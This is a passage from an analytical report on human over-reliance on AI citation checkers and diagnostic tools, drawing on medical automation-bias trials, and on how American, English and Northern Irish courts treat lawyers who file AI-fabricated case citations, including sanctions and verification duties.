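When doctors thought that a source supported a wrong answer, 65% of them abandoned their own correct answer, compared with 8% when they saw no support. The groups are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The sources may not explain all of it, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared supported. A doctor who was already inclined to agree with CORA may have read its sources less critically.

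Deferring to an answer with apparent support was often sensible. CORA was right in 84% of the 144 decisions in the top row and 67% of the 75 in the bottom row. A doctor who always switched in the top-row cases would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23. So a policy that improves average accuracy can still produce many cases of over-reliance, which an average score would not show.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received sound recommendations throughout, while the other received recommendations with serious errors deliberately planted in three of the six cases.

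The doctors who received the errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If that difference came entirely from the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

No group in that trial worked without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the planted errors led doctors away from a diagnosis they would have got right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, and correct ones made a right decision much more likely.

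The effect varies with a professional's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. Experience also protected radiologists in the mammogram study, though far from completely.

### How far the medical results apply to lawyers

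None of these experiments tested a citation checker, and the ones with doctors measured diagnosis. A doctor has to weigh incomplete evidence and may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, while a lawyer can usually settle a doubt about a citation by reading the opinion. The medical results are therefore most relevant to lawyers who stop reading opinions and least to those who use the checker's report to decide which opinions to read first.

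Wrong advice was also more common in these trials than it would be on the example brief. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations given to one group were wrong, and in the mammogram experiment nearly a third were wrong after the first ten. On the example brief, only about 1% of the citations that GPT-5.4 cleared would be wrong. A lawyer could check dozens of correct clearances without finding a reason to doubt the tool. That might make the rare error even easier to miss, but these trials can't show how much easier.

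Lawyers, like doctors, face the situation that Chanda and colleagues studied, in which a confident answer comes with a source that seems relevant. Legal sources may be even more persuasive, because a real judicial opinion on the right subject looks like authority for almost any claim about it. This is a reason to expect the same effect in law, but it still needs to be measured there.

### Showing the source passage

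The simplest remedy is to put the relevant passage beside the claim, so that checking takes seconds. The experiment with 2,784 people supports this indirectly, because participants corrected fewer errors when correction took more work. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which evidence that users could verify reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. They also describe a study of 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time spent on legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve speed or quality.

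Their own experiment had no group that saw recommendations without the passages, so it can't show how much the passages helped. In the CORA results, doctors who saw sources that seemed to support a wrong answer usually accepted it. Showing a source is therefore not enough if the software picks the few lines that best support its answer.

The passage shown beside each claim should include enough surrounding text to show whose view it is, as with the argument the court rejected in *Watson v. State of California*. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) also aims to point reviewers to what a summary left out, which these passages can't do.

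### A "could not verify" status

The separate "could not verify" result recommended earlier might also keep users from trusting a verdict that has no evidence behind it. Orson Xu, who led the *Nature Medicine* study, similarly suggests in Columbia DBMI's article that health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on an answer.

None of the experiments tested such a label. The nearest evidence is the bottom row of the CORA table. When doctors saw no support, their caution protected them from bad advice, and they kept 23 of 25 right answers. But they also missed much of the good advice, adopting only 17 of the 50 right answers that CORA offered. A lawyer faces less of a trade-off, because "could not verify" prompts them to open the case, which can settle the matter. But the label would lose its value if it appeared on half the citations.

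### Reading the source before the verdict

In the *Nature Medicine* study, doctors as well as laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a customized GPT-4 and found no clear advantage in answering before seeing its analysis. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

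The two studies are compatible. The AI in this trial scored at least as well on its own as the doctors did with its help, and nobody planted errors in its advice, so deferring to it usually helped. Seeing the verdict first may make people more likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong, so the order would matter most when the tool is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses could influence the AI's. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% when the AI had gone first. A lawyer who wants an independent check should therefore not tell the software what conclusion to expect.

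A lawyer who read every source before seeing the tool's verdict would save no time, since reading the sources for all 40 citations in the earlier example would take 12.8 hours. A firm could instead hide the verdicts, until the lawyer has read the sources, for only the few citations that an argument depends on and a random sample of the rest. Comparing the lawyer's answers with the tool's would also show how often the tool is wrong on the firm's work.

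### Planting known errors

A firm could also add known errors to a copy of a brief and see whether its usual process catches them. This would test how well the checker and the people work together, which a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't measure. Researchers planted errors in several of the experiments above to measure over-reliance, but it is still unknown whether regular tests would keep people alert.

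If all the planted errors are invented cases, the checker will catch nearly all of them, and reviewers may then trust it too much on misstated holdings, much as the radiologists came to trust the suggestions after ten good ones. A useful test would include altered quotations, wrong pages and real cases that don't support the point. It would also need to be fairly large, because even if reviewers caught all of 20 planted errors, the process could still be missing up to 14% of such errors.

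Training people about AI is easier to arrange, but in the Pakistani trial even 20 hours of it did not prevent serious harm from wrong advice. Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the results can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

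## Who must check, and what counts as having checked

American and British courts hold the person who signs or files a document responsible for its contents, including any bad citations, whatever tools were used to prepare or check it. The strictest rulings require that person to read every cited case. A checking tool's report may help a lawyer show reasonable care, but no published ruling appears to have depended on one.

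### What a signature certifies in American courts

In federal trial courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify only what they believe after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest mistake does not break the rule if the lawyer took reasonable care. Steptoe explains that appeals courts apply the same duty through their own rules.

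State rules of professional conduct, which mostly follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules, add other duties. Lawyers must be competent and diligent and must supervise the people who work for them. They must also be candid, which means never knowingly making a false statement to a court and correcting any important one they have made. Carelessness is enough to violate the duty of competence, but a lawyer violates the duty of candor only by acting knowingly.

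The association applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, under which the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract. The standard is stricter in court work, where lawyers must review the citations and analysis and correct any errors before filing. The opinion is advisory, so state rules and court decisions determine what a lawyer has to do.

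The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) is the fullest judicial account of that duty. At Mike Sethi's immigration firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. Sethi signed the briefs, but no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. One brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to two real opinions that do not contain them.

The judges wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing such a brief, so it generally doesn't matter whether a model or a person made up the citations. They also held that a competent lawyer must "read and reason" as well as confirm that the cases are real and "the subject matter roughly on point". Under that standard, the lawyer with the 40-citation brief has to read all 40 cases, including the 33 or so that a checker would clear.

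### The rules in England and Northern Ireland

England's High Court reached a similar position a year earlier in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), after lawyers in two lawsuits had cited fictitious cases. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check its accuracy. They decided against contempt proceedings, but told law firm partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands that duty, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). They also referred a supervising solicitor back to his regulator, and one question was how he had checked the barrister's competence and experience (Edge, 2025).

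England has no specific court rule on the subject yet. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended a practice direction to clarify how lawyers must verify AI output. Practice directions are instructions that supplement the court rules. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council also rejected a general duty to name the tools. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) adds that it rejected a duty to ask the court's permission first.

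Treating lawyers and witnesses differently makes sense. A lawyer is responsible for a legal argument however it was written, and a judge can test it by reading the cases. A witness's statement is valuable because it is in the witness's own words, which nobody can look up.

Northern Ireland has gone further, with a practice direction that takes effect on 6 January 2027. It requires someone to review and verify AI-assisted material independently, and verifying it with another AI system will not be sufficient, as Irish Legal News reports in *NI*. This is the most direct answer so far to whether a checking tool can satisfy the duty. The direction clearly covers a lawyer who asks one chatbot to check another, but it is less clear whether a database lookup that follows fixed rules counts as an AI system.

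### Whether running a checker is enough

The case for accepting a checker's report starts with Rule 11's requirement of a "reasonable" inquiry. A lawyer who runs a well-tested checker on the final draft, opens every citation it flags and reads the cases that the argument depends on has made a far better inquiry than one who skims the brief. Software is also better than people at some tasks, such as comparing a title with the record behind a link, which the reviewers in *Concord v. Anthropic* got wrong. Under the commentary on the Model Rules, lawyers should already be keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, so judges may one day consider it careless *not* to run a checker.

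A report from a checking tool also gives a lawyer better evidence of having checked than a bare assertion. Clearbrief promotes its Cite Check Report partly as a record of who reviewed what. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, advises lawyers to pull the source for every cited case and to document a supervisor's approval. Rovini gives this advice after describing *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's lawyer admitted using AI but claimed to have checked the papers. The court did not believe the claim because the borrower's five filings cited at least 23 fabricated cases.

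The case against accepting a program's check in place of the lawyer's is that the duty is personal. The Ninth Circuit judges treated Sethi's signature as a statement that he had reviewed the brief and its authorities himself, and they rejected his excuse that he had left cite-checking to subordinates. They also quoted *Noland*, which bars lawyers from delegating the job to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology". By this reasoning, a program can't do the lawyer's checking for him if even a law graduate can't.

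A report proves that the software ran on a particular draft, but not that anyone read a case. A log could even show that no one did, if it records someone approving 40 citations in five minutes. A report could also be evidence of more than carelessness, because a lawyer who files a citation it marked red will find it hard to deny knowing about the problem, and a violation of the candor rule requires knowledge.

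Deciding whether an opinion supports a proposition takes judgment, and software is least reliable at it, so the case against accepting a software check in place of a lawyer's is stronger there. To confirm that an opinion exists or that a quotation is exact, a lookup or a word search does what a person would do, and a judge would gain little by making the lawyer repeat it by hand. But a lawyer who has to read the opinion anyway saves little time by leaving those checks to software.

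The closest ruling is *Noland*, where the lawyer had run his briefs through other chatbots and still had to pay $10,000. It is weak evidence of how a court would treat a purpose-built checker with access to the opinions, especially since he had not read the final briefs. A good record of checking might do more to reduce a penalty than to avoid one. Rovini lists the factors that usually determine the amount, including the number of fakes, whether the lawyer kept filing them after a warning, and how promptly he or she corrected them. A court could easily consider honest, documented effort along with these.

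To be of much use, the record would have to identify the version of the brief, the database searched, the citations the tool could not check, the person who opened each opinion, and the passage that person relied on. Software cannot truthfully fill in the last two items by itself.

### Lawyers who sign or defend someone else's work

Several lawyers often sign one brief, and a lawyer from another state usually needs a local lawyer to join the filing. Each signer has the full duty to check it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 federal case in Wyoming, one lawyer added cases that AI had invented, and two others, including the local lawyer, signed without checking. The judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each.

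Lawyers can't excuse a failure to check citations by blaming a subordinate. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, in which lawyers claimed that a law clerk had mistakenly filed an earlier version of a brief. The judge replied that lawyers must read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work before filing. He or she ordered both the lawyers and their firms to pay the other side's fees for finding the fake cases and seeking sanctions.

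A lawyer can be penalized without signing the brief. Only Sethi's name was on the *LNU* briefs, but his colleague William Rounds argued the appeal. Rounds told the Ninth Circuit judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. He received the same penalty as Sethi. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the two lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first corrected the brief. Instead, the lawyers had called the fake citations typographical errors, and the real cases they offered as replacements did not support the brief's points either.

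### Opponents who miss the fakes

Judges increasingly expect lawyers to notice invented cases in their opponents' briefs. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, and wrote that lawyers must complete "a basic cite-check" of each other's briefs, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that the opposing lawyer's failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". At the argument in *Landberg v. City of New York*, a judge told the respondent's lawyer that it was "your responsibility also to alert the court", Black reports.

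None of these judges is reported to have punished the lawyer who missed the fakes, and the Ninth Circuit mentioned only in passing that the government's lawyers had not flagged those in *LNU*. The usual consequence is financial. In *Noland*, the other side got no attorney fees because it had not alerted the court, but in *Williams v. Honl* an Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 in fees to a party whose lawyers had found the errors. Barago also describes *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which one defendant asked for fees only after two others had exposed the fakes. The judge refused because there was no evidence that its lawyer had spent any particular time on them.

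The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes the harshest result, in a dispute over a dog named Kyra. Torres Campos wanted shared custody and visits. His former partner's lawyer refused in a letter that cited two invented cases. Torres Campos's own lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order citing them, and the court adopted it. On appeal, the judges agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that Torres Campos had lost the right to challenge it because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

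The lawyer in that case had put the fake citations in her own document, so the ordinary duty to verify one's own filings already applied. The ruling does not establish that a client loses an argument whenever their lawyer overlooks a fake citation in someone else's brief.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Another objection is that the innocent side's client pays for the checking unless the court later shifts the fees. April Dawson, a law school associate dean, argues in the same article that a good advocate reads the other side's cases anyway. That is true of the important ones, but Wilkinson says lawyers used to check an opponent's citations only when something seemed off.

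A checking tool is well suited to the opposing lawyer, who has to find the brief's problems but doesn't have to vouch for it. That lawyer can reasonably read the flagged citations and the main cases and leave the rest. Acting early also helps. In 2026, Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell about errors in an emergency bankruptcy motion, and Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its filings and reported the errors to the court.

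### Judges' orders and court screening

The dog case also embarrassed the trial court, which had signed an order citing a fake case. The appeals court warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign an order, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how a fake case gains legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. In the dog case, the fake citation went from a letter to a proposed order to a signed one, and each step made it look more trustworthy to the next reader.

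Court staff can also introduce the errors. In October 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders that the judges later withdrew.

Even the order in *LNU* contains mistakes. As filed, it once cites *Noland* to volume 336 of the California appellate reports, fifth series, instead of volume 114. The number 336 belongs to a different reporter that also prints the case. The order also swaps the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues measured for Westlaw (33%) and Lexis (17%). A lookup would flag the first mistake, but someone would have to compare the order with the study to find the second. Neither affects the ruling, and there is no sign that AI caused them.

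Courts disclose little about how they screen filings. BriefCatch has offered its checker to court clients, and Westlaw has sold judges Quick Check Judicial for several years. Quick Check Judicial compares the parties' briefs and suggests authorities they left out. In the published rulings, however, courts seem to check mostly by hand. The *LNU* judges looked at briefs Sethi had filed in two other appeals and found nonexistent cases in both. The judges in *Dec v. Mullin* complained of "unnecessary work on a case within a case".

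Automatically rejecting briefs with unresolved citations would be unfair if a court used only free data. CourtListener lacked about 10% of the real citations in the Princeton sample. If the gaps fell at random, an honest brief with 30 citations would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one unresolved citation. A court with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription could resolve most of them, but staff would still have to check the rest before accusing anyone.

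### Whether penalties deter

Many of these penalties are officially meant to deter. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position, and the *LeTennier* court gave deterrence as a reason for its fines. The table adds cases from Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC, 2026 WL 1693424 (Cal. Ct. App. 2026)* (2026), Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) and Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026).

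| Case | Penalty | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeTennier*, New York, 2026 | $7,500 for the lawyer, $2,500 for the client | More than half the fakes came after a warning | Rovini |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York federal court, February 2026 | Default judgment against the client | The lawyer ignored an opponent's warning and gave the judge false answers | Barago |
| *Torres Campos*, California, March 2026 | $5,000 | The former partner's lawyer cited the fakes repeatedly | Daily Journal |
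| *Quinteros*, California, 2026 | $5,000 to the opponent, $1,000 to the court | Fake cases, fake quotations and misrepresented authority | Proskauer |
| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 and a six-month suspension for each lawyer | False explanations to the court | Ninth Circuit |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi federal court, June 2026 | Removal of all four lawyers, and a two-year ban for two of them | Both sides cited invented cases | Steptoe |
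| *Mazaheri*, Ontario, June 2026 | C$31,150 in costs | A suspended lawyer, representing himself, didn't check AI output | Law Times |
| *SRA v Kumar*, England, August 2026 | Removal from the register of foreign lawyers | He used AI again after the first errors came to light | Lee |

Most of the American fines are close to the $5,000 in *Mata*, but judges now add other penalties, such as suspensions and bans. The tribunal in *Kumar* was also dealing with a criminal conviction, but it made clear that it would have struck the lawyer off for the AI errors alone. The default judgment in *Flycatcher* mainly harms the client, who loses the case because of what the lawyer did.

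A fine alone can cost a lawyer less than the work it is meant to encourage. At the pace assumed earlier, reading every case in the 40-citation brief takes nearly 13 hours, worth about $3,800 at an assumed $300 an hour. That is more than either lawyer's fine in *LNU*. A lawyer on a flat fee who considered only the fine would save money by not reading, even if the court was certain to catch the fakes. Six months without cases in that court is a much stronger reason to read.

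Steptoe argues that modest fines did not slow the spread of fake citations, pointing to a worldwide count that was still climbing in June 2026. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who tracks these cases in Canada, told Law Times that Canadian decisions involving fake citations rose from seven in 2024 to 87 in 2025, with 74 more in roughly the first half of 2026. Zheng expects the problem to get worse despite heavier penalties, because newer models invent citations that look more realistic. But Charlotin's worldwide figures fell over the first three quarters of 2026.

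Neither trend shows whether penalties work. The number of cases also depends on how many people draft with AI and how carefully judges look for fakes. If lawyers' use of AI doubled while the number of fakes stayed level, the error rate would have halved. 81% of the Canadian decisions also involve people representing themselves, who are unlikely to follow rulings about lawyers' discipline. Only 32 involve lawyers, which is too few to show whether any one penalty changed their behavior.

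The repeat offenders are more discouraging, because the filers in *LeTennier* and *Kumar* kept making errors after someone had pointed out the first ones, when the threat of punishment should have been strongest. But these are among the worst cases, and people who learned from a warning rarely appear in later rulings.

A better test would run a checker on lawyers' filings from before and after a severe ruling such as *Withers*, and compare them in that court and in similar ones. The sample would include briefs nobody had complained about. Research on crime generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. If that holds for lawyers, routine screening would probably deter them more than larger fines would.

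### The same duty without a lawyer

Rule 11 applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers. Judges can consider a self-represented person's lack of training when deciding what inquiry was reasonable, but a fake case still can't support an argument. Northern Ireland's direction also covers people who represent themselves. The English working group's remit did not include them, but the group recommended that the council consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that the group's chair, Sir Colin Birss, who will soon head the civil courts, has suggested a strict page limit for their case outlines. Shorter outlines would probably contain fewer citations to check, but those could still be false.

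Some of the tools are affordable. Black lists CaseRead, which is free and accepts up to 50,000 characters (about 8,000 words). BrentWorks CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document. Such tools can expose many invented cases if the person knows to use one.

The duty to read and reason is harder to meet. Many opinions are free to read, but someone without training may mistake a dissent or a rejected argument for the law. A lawyer who doubts a checker's result can rely on professional judgment, but a person without a lawyer may have only another chatbot to ask. In Northern Ireland, that chatbot's answer won't count as verification.

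Courts could help by looking up the citations in each document when it is filed and telling the filer which ones they could not find. They could ask for a copy of each missing case without accusing anyone, and the filer could then withdraw a fake citation before a judge or an opponent spent hours looking for it.
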